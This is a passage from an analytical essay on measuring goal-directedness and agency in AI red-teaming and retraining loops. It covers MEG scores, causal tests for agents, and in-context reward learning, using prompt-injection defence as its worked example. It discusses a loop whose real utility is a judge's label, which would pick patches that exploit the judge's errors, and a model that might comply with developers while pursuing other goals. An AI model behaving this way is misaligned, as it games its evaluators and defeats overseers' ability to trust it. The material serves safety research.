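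For a single decision, all of these most-random policies have the same form. If s is what the system observes and d is one of its options, then

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / sum over options d′ of exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best option, and when β is negative, it favours the worst. For the 80% mouse, β is log 2.

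Finally, the observer finds the policy in this family that best predicts the actual choices and subtracts the score of a uniform guess. If π is the system's actual policy and n_D is the number of options at decision D, then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ sum over decisions D of ( log π_β(D | what D observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The logarithms are natural, so MEG is measured in *nats*, and 0.69 nats equal one bit. The best prediction of the 80% mouse scores −0.50 and a uniform guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69.

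If there are several steps, the utility in the exponent has to include the value of later choices, which an algorithm can compute by working backwards from the last step. A search then raises β when the actual policy achieves more utility than the predicted one, lowers β when the actual policy achieves less, and settles where the two are equal.

### Properties of the score

The score is at least zero, because the uniform policy is always among the candidates, and at most the sum of log n_D over all decisions, because a prediction can at best give probability 1 to each action the system takes. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is uniquely best or uniquely worst for the goal. If many policies do equally well, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal, and the score is lower.

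Multiplying the utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. Before MEG, researchers often put the utility function directly into the exponential formula with β fixed at 1. With that method, the prediction for the mouse that always goes to the cheese scores −0.13, but doubling the utility function changes the score to −0.018, even though the goal is the same.

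The constant can also be negative, so a system gets the same score for a goal as for its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than chance, but use the unsigned version for simplicity.

A system that cannot affect its supposed goal scores zero, because all its policies earn the same utility and the most random of them is the uniform policy.

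If the observer does not know the goal, they can specify a class of utility functions and take the highest score that any of them gives. The class can include every utility function on some chosen *target variables*. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, the observer only has to try three cases, in which the mouse prefers cheese, avoids it or is indifferent.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score cannot always separate a means from an end. Suppose that a patch affects a company's revenue only through the attacks it blocks, and that once we know which attacks it blocked, knowing the choice of patch doesn't help us predict revenue. The loop then scores at least as high for some goal about blocked attacks as for any goal about revenue. This helps an observer who cannot see the company's accounts, but a high score for blocking attacks does not show that blocking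 them is the final aim.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. Wind sometimes blows the system an extra square upwards. The known-utility score uses this reward. The unknown-utility score uses a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicts the behaviour.

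In one experiment, the system followed the best policy but moved at random with probability ε.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behaviour becomes random, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising. At ε = 0.1 the policy is the best one for the real reward apart from occasional random moves, but some other utility function predicts it far better than the real reward does. This is probably because of the cliff. Under the exponential formula, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas this system makes random moves just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

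In the other experiment, the policy was always optimal, but the goal grew from one square to four, which made it easier to reach.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-utility score decreases as the task gets easier, but it decreases only up to three goal squares and rises again at four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behavior better than the real one. With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score is below the known-utility score, although a search that could find the real reward should do at least as well. The network can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound.

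### Scoring the loop

Suppose that in the worked example *a* dominates the attacks in half of the rounds and *b* in the other half, and that the dominant family always supplies 80% of them. As before, aiming at the dominant family blocks 74% of attacks and aiming at the other blocks 26%. If the loop patches the dominant family in 80% of rounds, it blocks

0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644

or 64.4% of attacks. The most random policy that blocks this many also chooses the dominant family 80% of the time, with β at about 2.9. The score per round is

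0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 + log 2 = 0.19

out of a possible 0.69, the same as for the mouse. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the goal over random choice by about 1.2, so ten rounds give about 7 to 1.

The observer should discount a score estimated from a short record. MacDermott and colleagues say that replacing the expectation in the formula with an average over observed choices gives an unbiased estimate. But the observer also fits β to those same choices, which pushes the estimate up. A loop that patches by flipping a coin has a true score of zero, yet its estimated score over five rounds averages 0.12 nats per round, more than half the score of the 80% loop.

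If neither the outcome-selecting loop nor the log-following loop makes mistakes, both score 0.69. They also both score 0.69 while the patching tool malfunctions. Only the outcome-selecting loop switches to the better patch during the malfunction, but the unsigned score treats consistently good and consistently bad choices alike. With the minus sign, the log-following loop would score −0.69. The sign shows that the two loops behave differently, though it would be odd to conclude that the log-following loop has the goal of making attacks succeed.

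### Scoring the frozen model

An observer can also draw the boundary around the frozen model, whose decisions are its answers to individual attacks. Suppose its patch works perfectly, so that it refuses every attack from family *a* and none from family *b*. Refusing serves the goal "refuse attacks" equally well in both families, so the best prediction based on that goal is the same refusal rate for both. The table compares this goal with the narrower goal of refusing *a* and answering *b*.

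| Share of attacks from *a* | "Refuse attacks" | "Refuse *a*, answer *b*" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 (worse than chance) | 0.69 |

When *a* makes up 80% of attacks, the model refuses 80% of them and gets the same 0.19 as the loop. When *a* makes up 50%, it scores zero. The model is the same in both rows, and only the attackers differ. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the distribution of inputs, and point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places.

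The loop has the same problem if it makes more mistakes when one family dominates than when the other does. Suppose it always patches *a* when *a* dominates, but patches *b* in only 60% of the rounds where *b* dominates. If each family dominates half the time, the loop patches the dominant family in 80% of rounds and scores 0.19. If *a* dominates 80% of the time, it does so in 92% of rounds and scores 0.41.

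The right-hand column never changes, but it contains almost no information because the narrow goal just describes what the model does. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. This resembles McGregor and colleagues' result that any such policy is uniquely optimal for something. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it produces, and that the target variables should exclude the system's own actions. For the frozen model, a better target would be whether the attacker obtained the private data.

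### Why scores at different boundaries are not comparable

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. With two options per decision, ten releases allow at most 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats, while ten thousand answers allow about 6,900. A frozen model that scores 0.19 nats on each of ten thousand answers totals about 1,900 nats, but a loop that made the best possible choice in all ten releases totals 6.9. Directly comparing these totals would make the frozen model seem almost 280 times as goal-directed as the loop that built it.

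The total measures evidence, and ten thousand answers provide more evidence than ten releases. But the question is usually how strongly a goal guides each choice. Dividing the total by its maximum gives the loop 100% and the frozen model 28%, which seems closer to what people mean by goal-directedness. However, the percentage ignores the amount of evidence, so a loop that has made only one correct choice also gets 100%. An observer comparing boundaries should therefore report both the percentage and the number of decisions.

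Even the percentage depends on how the observer lists the options. Suppose the developer has two nearly identical patches against *a* and one against *b*, and counts them as three options. A loop that always patches the dominant family gets 0.41 nats in a round where *a* dominates, because two of the three options are right, and 1.10 nats in a round where *b* dominates, because only one is.

The exponential formula also treats the duplicates as separate options. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that this formula follows from a few conditions on choice, one of which is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. That condition is doubtful for duplicate patches. If a loop chooses the patch against *a* with odds of 4 to 1, the condition implies that adding a copy of that patch raises the odds of patching *a* to 8 to 1, although the attackers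 and the loop's aims have not changed.

### Objections to the measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG using variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so no strategy is better than any other and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They accept that MEG gives zero when there is no cheese, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. The objection is not very damaging if the score measures evidence. When nothing the mouse does makes a difference, its behaviour provides no evidence about what it wants, so zero is the right score. The definition also gives zero for the black hole, provided that the mouse ends up with the same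 utility whichever way it goes.

MEG measures how well a goal predicts the loop's choices, not how much those choices achieve. If the patching tool is equally likely to hit either family (p = 0.5), the choice of patch makes no difference and the 80% loop scores zero. At p = 0.51, patching the dominant family blocks only 1.2 percentage points more attacks than patching the other, but the loop already scores the full 0.19, because β can be as large as the prediction requires.

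Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how an observer could distinguish one goal from a slightly more specific one, such as whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. For a red-teaming loop, the two goals might be fewer successful attacks and a better score from the judge. An observer can't tell these apart from a record in which the judge is always right. The observer needs cases where the judge was wrong, and can't find them from the score alone.

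They also object that the measure assumes a single agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the causal diagram contains a loop. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Attackers who study each release are in a similar position to the second mouse. Because releases come one at a time, an observer can avoid the circularity by treating the attackers' response as coming after each release. The observer would then need to know how attackers would have responded to patches the developer never released.

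That information is hard to get even when attackers do not react. To compute the score, an observer must know what the other options would have achieved, such as the 26% in the worked example. MacDermott and colleagues accept that past records are not enough and that someone must be able to run different policies in the environment. A developer can do this against simulated attackers, but would find it hard to justify releasing deliberately poor patches to real users. MacDermott and colleagues also expect the calculation to require too much computation in large problems, and their own experiments are small.

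Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses such a measure as a premise in an argument about human override of AI systems, replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. These positions differ less than they seem to, because observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goal and the mix of attacks will calculate the same score, but the mathematics does not determine those choices.

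MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running the measure on changed environments might separate real goals from accidental ones, but leave this to future work. In the worked example, this appears to help. If the patching tool malfunctions in half of the rounds, with p at 0.3, the outcome-selecting loop still scores 0.69, while the log-following loop's score falls to 0.05. The scores differ only if the observer counts the tool's state among the things the log-following loop could have responded to. If the observer leaves it out, always patching the dominant family is the best policy available to the log-following loop, which then also scores 0.69.

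### Later extensions

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar measures confuse wanting to do something with being able to do it. Everitt was also an author of the MEG paper. The newer measure is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's capabilities − random performance)

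so 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities and 0 that it does no better than chance. The 80% loop blocks 64.4% of attacks, a random loop would block 50%, and 74% is the most that the patching tool allows, which gives 0.144 / 0.24 = 0.6. But suppose that the log misidentifies the dominant family in one round out of five and the loop does its best with what it has. The most it can achieve is then 64.4%, and its score is 1. The MEG of the same loop is 0.19 if the observer models the decision as seeing the true dominant family.

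To measure capabilities separately, Everitt and colleagues gave language models small tasks with toy blocks and then combined them. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using noisy measurements that it could repeat as often as it liked. They tested how accurately it could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, and simulated how tall a tower it should have been able to build. Every model took fewer measurements when estimation was only one step in a larger task, and most fell short of what they could have done. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. They ran these tests in March and April 2025, partly on models that were already old, and the tasks are artificial, so the method matters more here than how the models ranked. Applying it to a red-teaming pipeline would require testing the red-teamer, the judge and the trainer separately.

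Such a pipeline also raises the question of when several parts make one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) say in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that MEG and its predecessors do not formally address this question. They count a group as one agent if a simpler model, in which a single rational agent replaces the group, correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the parts. One of their examples, *actor-critic* learning, resembles a trainer and a judge. The actor picks actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the real reward. Neither maximises the real reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one reward-maximising agent describes the pair correctly.

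They also simulated five countries, whose 1,000 citizens in total voted on pollution levels, and then changed the citizens' preferences. They tested how well a model with one agent per country predicted the new levels, compared with assuming no change. The model cut the error by 95.0% under a voting system that charges people for their influence on the result, and by 88.6% when the median vote won, but it did 9.3% worse than the baseline when a randomly chosen citizen decided. So the rule that combines the parts can determine whether the whole behaves like an agent. In a red-teaming pipeline, the release gate would be the obvious place to look for such a rule.

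All of these measures rely on behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour is insufficient, partly because a system with other goals may act as its developers wish when that serves its purposes. They had a language model navigate a grid, and decoded a rough map of the grid and some of the planned moves from its internal activity. When they put a useless key in the grid, the model collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Scoring the model only on its assigned goal would have counted these moves as random error.

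An adaptation loop should be easier to inspect than a neural network, since much of it is ordinary code, test results and written decisions. In the worked example, both loops have the same score, but anyone who reads the two programs can see which loop measures outcomes.

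## The causal definition of an agent

An observer who cannot read the two programs can still tell the loops apart by changing what patches do and watching how each loop responds. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm, for example, sets its prices to make a profit, and would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

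To compute MEG, an observer has to say in advance which variables are decisions and what the goal might be. Kenton and colleagues want the observer to discover both through experiments, starting with only a list of variables and the ability to change them.

### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. D is the direction the mouse chooses, left or right. The floor is icy, so its position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. The graph is

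D → X → U

This graph leaves out how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how that variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of X contains p, and the mechanism of U contains q.

An observer can now make two kinds of change. Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left square changes X, but the mouse has already chosen and cannot adapt. Spreading grit on the ice for good changes the mechanism of X, and a mouse that learns over many rounds has time to adapt to this *mechanism intervention*. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which sets out the framework that Kenton and colleagues adapted, calls such changes *pre-policy* interventions because they come before the agents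 select their policies. Later changes are *post-policy*.

With the original numbers, going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30% of the time. If q falls to 0.1, the figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. The figures also swap if p falls to 0.25, so the graph needs an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D too.

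Researchers who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms do not depend on one another, so they draw no arrows between them. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however mountainous the country is. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule, which changes when the consequences of the agent's actions change. An arrow between mechanisms is therefore a sign that there might be an agent, although other things can produce such an arrow too.

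### Terminal edges

The mouse responds to changes in the ice, but only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. To separate ends from means, the observer needs a way to disconnect variables. Kenton and colleagues use a *structural mechanism intervention*, a lasting change after which a variable no longer depends on the variables that used to influence it. For the mouse's position, this means

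Pr(X | D, new mechanism) = Pr(X | new mechanism)

Ice slippery enough to make p = 0.5 would have this effect, because the mouse would be equally likely to end up on either side, whichever it chose.

An arrow from the mechanism of an outcome W to the mechanism of a choice V is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

- The choice still responds to changes in how W comes about when nothing further along the graph depends on W. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
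- The choice stops responding to those changes when nothing depends on V. This shows that the system was responding because of what its choice could achieve.

If the observer makes the cheese independent of where the mouse stands, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the mechanism of X fails the first condition. The arrow from the mechanism of U meets it. Nothing in the graph depends on U, so there is nothing to disconnect, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. This arrow also meets the second condition, because the mouse stops responding to the cheese if its choice no longer affects its position. The arrow from the mechanism of U is therefore terminal.

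### The algorithms and the theorem

Kenton and colleagues turn these ideas into two algorithms. The discovery algorithm takes each ordered pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second changes. If it does under any setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so it has 30 such pairs. The algorithm then checks which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

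The identification algorithm uses only the terminal edges. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm correctly labels D a decision and U a utility, and treats X as an ordinary chance variable. If there are no terminal edges, it identifies no agents.

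Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities connect to one another and not to those of any other agent.
2. Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, whatever mechanism interventions the observer carries out.
3. An agent chooses between equally good policies by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
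4. Only decisions have terminal edges pointing into their mechanisms.
5. The observer can make any variable depend on its inputs in any way.

The following argument proves that the algorithms find every real decision. By assumption 1, a path runs from the decision D to one of the agent's utilities U. By assumption 5, the observer can make every variable on that path copy the one before it, so that U equals D. The agent then chooses D = 1. If the observer reverses the final link, so that U is 1 only when D is 0, the agent switches to D = 0. If the observer also disconnects D from everything after it, all choices are equally good, and by assumption 3 the agent does not react to the reversal. The edge is therefore terminal.

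The theorem also states that the algorithms never label something else as a decision. This part follows directly from assumption 4, which rules out such errors, so it gives little reassurance about a system where assumption 4 might be false.

Kenton and colleagues consider assumption 1 the most restrictive. It excludes, for example, a robot and a human who share a utility, and the algorithms wrongly merge those two into one agent. They might also merge a red-teamer and a trainer that both earn reward for the robustness of the final model.

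Without these assumptions, the algorithms still find a decision if three conditions hold. First, the variables include the decision's utility or a variable on the causal path from the decision to that utility. Second, that variable matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Third, the observer can make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. However, without the assumptions, the algorithms may also report decisions that are not real.

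### The thermostat and the training process

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent.

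Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The trained policy generally is not, because its weights are frozen and it cannot adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They accept that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

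This verdict is compatible with most of what Drexler said about training. He denied that a training system seeks reward, since it gives out rewards rather than receiving them. The causal definition applies regardless of who receives the reward. Its test is whether the trained policy would have been different if actions had had different consequences, and Drexler could agree that it would.

The verdict also applies specifically to reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on what an output achieves in the training environment. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples is a harder case. If the responses in those examples stopped protecting users, the training program would still teach the model those responses, and only the people who choose the examples could correct this.

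In an online discussion that Kenton and colleagues started about the paper, the researcher Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different environment, so evolution is the agent and the reflex expresses its decision. He compared the reflex to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers. He also hoped to find a definition of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

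By this reasoning, nearly everything people have designed is part of some agent, including Dennett's lectern if we count the carpenter as part of the system. A language model combined with all the people and programs behind it therefore passes the test too, but this result is not very informative. We learn more by asking whether the loop would adapt if its program stayed the same.

### Testing the three versions of the worked example

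What follows applies Kenton and colleagues' test to red-teaming loops, which they did not study. The worked example has the same structure as the mouse example, with the patch's aim as D, the family of attacks it blocks as X and the outcome of the attack as U. The mix of attacks, q, is part of the mechanism of U, as the location of the cheese is in the mouse example.

Because releases repeat, an observer can naturally separate mechanisms from ordinary variables. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate this with a *bandit algorithm*, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, and that reward depended on the mechanism that generates rewards. If the observer leaves the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, a direct arrow remains from the reward mechanism to the policy. Trial results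 carry this information from round to round in the outcome-selecting loop, and the log carries it in the log-following loop.

Suppose p falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and stays there. Aiming at *a* then blocks 26% of attacks, and aiming at *b* blocks 74%. As in the earlier malfunctions, the outcome-selecting loop switches to *b* and the log-following loop keeps aiming at *a*.

That result does not disqualify the log-following loop, which still responds to changes in q. To test whether the response is terminal, the observer has to remove the effect of aiming a patch. Suppose every patch is equally likely to block either family, wherever the loop aims it (p = 0.5). Both aims then block half of all attacks, whatever q is. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the outcome-selecting loop has no reason to change its aim, but the log-following loop still moves from *a* to *b*. Its choice depends on which attacks are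 common, not on what a patch would achieve. The arrow is therefore not terminal, so this loop adapts but is not an agent under the definition.

| Lasting change | Outcome-selecting loop | Log-following loop | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| q falls to 0.2, patches work normally | switches to *b* | switches to *b* | stays on *a* |
| p falls to 0.1 | switches to *b* | stays on *a* | stays on *a* |
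| q falls to 0.2, patches have no effect | no response | switches to *b* | stays on *a* |

Like the thermostat, the log-following loop forms an agent together with its designers, because they would have written a different program if they had known that patches would block the wrong family. The frozen model does not respond to anything, but it is part of an agent if the outcome-selecting loop produced it.

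Terminal edges can also separate two goals that MEG could not tell apart on a record in which the judge was always right: blocking attacks and getting a good score from the judge. Let J be the judge's label, and suppose that the outcome-selecting loop picks its patches by J:

D → X → U → J

If the judge starts labeling successful attacks as failures and vice versa, the loop switches to the worse patch. If the judge starts labeling attacks at random, the loop stops responding to changes in q, even though q still affects how many users suffer an attack. So the loop's utility is the judge's label, and blocking attacks is only a means to it. In a pipeline where staff noticed the random labels and used user complaints instead, the choice of patch would still depend on q, and blocking attacks could be a goal for its own sake. If the observer leaves J out of the graph, the test identifies U as the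 utility in both pipelines.

A developer could run this experiment on simulated attacks without putting users at risk. The result would be useful because a loop whose only utility is the judge's label will also pick patches that exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Trainers that do not make the best choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in their series of posts *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* that the exact criteria for decisions and utilities require ideal game-theoretic players. Real trainers are not ideal, since they make many small adjustments to a model and stop when the budget runs out. For example, Google DeepMind's training of Gemini 2.5 protected far less against the strongest calendar attacks than a written warning did.

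The test can still work when the loop makes some poor choices, because the discovery algorithm needs only one change that alters the loop's choice. Suppose the release gate accepts a new patch only if it blocks at least 10 percentage points more attacks than the current one. If q falls to 0.45, *b* becomes the better aim by 8 points, but the loop wrongly stays with *a*. If q falls to 0.2, *b* is better by 48 points, so the loop switches and the algorithm draws the arrow.

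The assumption about ties is more fragile. A loop might try both patches and keep the better one, but follow its log when the results are about equal. This is sensible, since the more common family is usually the better one to patch. But when the observer makes patches ineffective, the results are always about equal, so the loop follows its log and responds to q. The algorithm removes a terminal edge after a single such response, so the loop would not count as an agent, even though it picks the better patch whenever there is a clear difference. Many real pipelines combine measurement with rules of thumb, so the strict test could reject nearly all of them.

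*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses a more flexible notation that does not assume decision-makers choose optimally. It describes each decision-maker by a *rationality relation*, which specifies the policies that the decision-maker might adopt given the mechanisms it responds to. These mechanisms include both p and q for the outcome-selecting loop, but only q for the log-following loop. Rewriting a loop's program is an intervention that replaces one relation with another. The notation describes imperfect loops accurately, but the observer still has to decide which relations make a system an agent.

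A graded measure would help with the loop that breaks ties by its log. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts by comparing its performance with and without the change. When p falls to 0.1, the loop that breaks ties by its log recovers from 26% to 74%, as does the pure outcome-selecting loop, while the log-following loop stays at 26%. On this measure, the loop that breaks ties by its log is as adaptive as the pure outcome-selecting loop, the one that passes the strict test.

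### Changes that the loop cannot detect

A loop can adapt only to changes it can detect, so Kenton and colleagues require that the agent be able to learn about each mechanism intervention. This requirement is hard to meet when a loop has a limited number of trials. Suppose q is 0.8 and p moves from 0.51 to 0.49. The better aim changes from *a* to *b*, but the advantage is only 1.2 percentage points. An outcome-selecting loop that tries each patch on 100 attacks will pick the better one about 57% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it would need about 9,400 attacks for each patch.

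A loop that fails to respond may just have had too little data. The formal method avoids this problem by measuring a decision rule only after learning has settled, which, strictly speaking, takes infinitely many rounds. A developer that releases a new version every month will have twelve rounds after a year, and the attackers will have changed their methods by then.

The change also has to last. An attacker who tries a new technique for one afternoon has made an ordinary change within a round, and a loop that retrains monthly cannot be expected to adapt to it in time. Roman Leventov, also discussing Kenton and colleagues' paper, argued that lasting and passing changes cannot be clearly separated for agents that reflect on their own policies, because such agents can change a policy in response to a single event. Red-teaming loops that include people can do this. For example, after a serious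 data leak, a company might rewrite its rules for choosing patches the same day.

Leventov also objected that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism or observe it separately, it exists only in the modeller's imagination. He concluded that Kenton and colleagues had not provided a valid way to discover agents from empirical data. Another commenter asked how much computation the method needs. With 20 binary variables, the discovery algorithm could need almost 100 million comparisons in the worst case, although Kenton and colleagues mention that faster methods exist under extra assumptions. Everitt replied that the main value of the work was conceptual. In his view, an experiment that someone could run in principle makes an informal argument precise even if nobody runs it.

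That defence considerably weakens the paper's claim to offer a way to find agents in data. But the method suits adaptation loops well. A developer can copy the loop, change how its patches work, and run it again on simulated attackers, which nobody can do with evolution or a government. The variables are also easier to identify than in an animal, because engineers have already separated the patch, the test result and the rule that connects them.

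### Frozen models that learn from their context

Kenton and colleagues wrote that a trained policy "in general" is not an agent, which allows for exceptions. Language models may be one, because they can change their behaviour in response to text they have just read. MacDermott and colleagues cite this ability when they place language models on the highest level of Dennett's scale, which classifies creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others.

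*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can arrive at the right answer. It may have learned the answer in training, may infer it from examples in its prompt (*in-context learning*), or may improve by reading a growing record of its own attempts and their rewards (*in-context reinforcement learning*). Only the last could make a frozen model an agent. According to *TR-ICRL* (2026), research on in-context reinforcement learning is based on the hypothesis that a network with fixed weights implicitly carries out a reinforcement-learning procedure as it processes its input.

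Whether such a model has an adaptive policy depends partly on what counts as a round. If a round is a whole conversation, the model observes the earlier replies and rewards during the round, and its rule for responding to them never changes, so its policy is fixed. If a round is one reply, the observer can leave the earlier replies out of the graph, as in the bandit example. A direct arrow then appears from the way replies earn rewards to the way the model replies, so the policy is adaptive even though the weights are the same.

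Experiments can establish whether the adaptation responds to the reward. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models repeat a task, each time showing them all their previous attempts and the numerical reward for each. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 attempted each of 100 problems 50 times. Another copy of GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards. With this feedback, GPT-4.1 found a correct solution to 90% of the problems, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and the experimenters picked the best.

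Performance fell when Song and colleagues removed the rewards, and they take this as evidence that the models perform reinforcement learning. In another experiment, a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training ended. Its score kept improving over 200 attempts, while the scores of competing methods soon levelled off.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a test much closer to the causal definition. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B programming problems and simulated science tasks, again with a growing record of its attempts. In some runs they reversed the rewards, so that the worst attempts had the highest scores, and in others they replaced the rewards with random numbers or left them out. A system that pursued the reward should have done worse and worse at the real task under reversed rewards. But the model still did much better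 than it did without any record, and on the programming problems it did only slightly worse than with true rewards. Random rewards and no rewards gave about the same improvement as true ones.

They then tested six models with fixed sets of previous attempts, changing only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of a model and a programming problem, 213 showed no improvement over attempts made without a record of previous ones. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards as with true ones. Only 14 improved and did best with true rewards. This count is somewhat biased against finding sensitivity to reward, since it treats a tie as insensitivity.

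Qwen-3.5-9B seems to have been mostly imitating the attempts it was shown. When Kwon and colleagues showed it ten earlier attempts without rewards, it produced the worst one in 3.1% of its outputs, compared with 0.7% when it saw no attempts. Adding the true rewards lowered this only to 2.5%. The order of the attempts mattered far more. When the best attempt was moved to the end of the record, the model repeated it in 13.2% of outputs, up from 3.0%. Attempts with their lines shuffled helped about as much as intact ones.

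The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Both teams found that frozen models improve as the record grows. Song and colleagues removed the rewards but did not reverse them, and they used larger models on some of their tasks. Kwon and colleagues did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion parameters. When they replaced the record with a written summary of what went wrong, they measured only how often the model repeated earlier attempts, not whether the rewards affected its performance. They also could not tell whether the models failed to understand the rewards or understood them but preferred to imitate something else. Still, their results with reversed rewards are good evidence that models of the size they tested mostly do not aim at the reward when they adapt in context.

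A frozen model might still adapt to pursue some other goal, such as finishing the user's task. If a button on a web page stops working, a browser agent may well find another route, and would then be responding to a change in what its actions do. But it starts the next user's session with the same weights and, unless the product stores memories, no record of what happened. Even a model that passed the causal test within a session could not move its defences from *a* to *b* as attacks shifted over several months. MacDermott and colleagues propose making mechanism interventions at different timescales. An hour-long change can test whether the model adapts within a session, but testing whether the loop adapts requires a change that lasts through several releases.

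## Whether retraining influences attackers or only follows them

In the worked example so far, the mix of attacks shifted for reasons unrelated to the patch. Real attackers also study each release and adjust to it. A retraining loop *tracks* attackers if it fits each new version to the attacks now arriving, and *steers* them if it selects versions partly for how attackers behave after the release. A tracking loop also influences attackers, because every release does, but it does not select versions for that effect.

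### Models that change their own data

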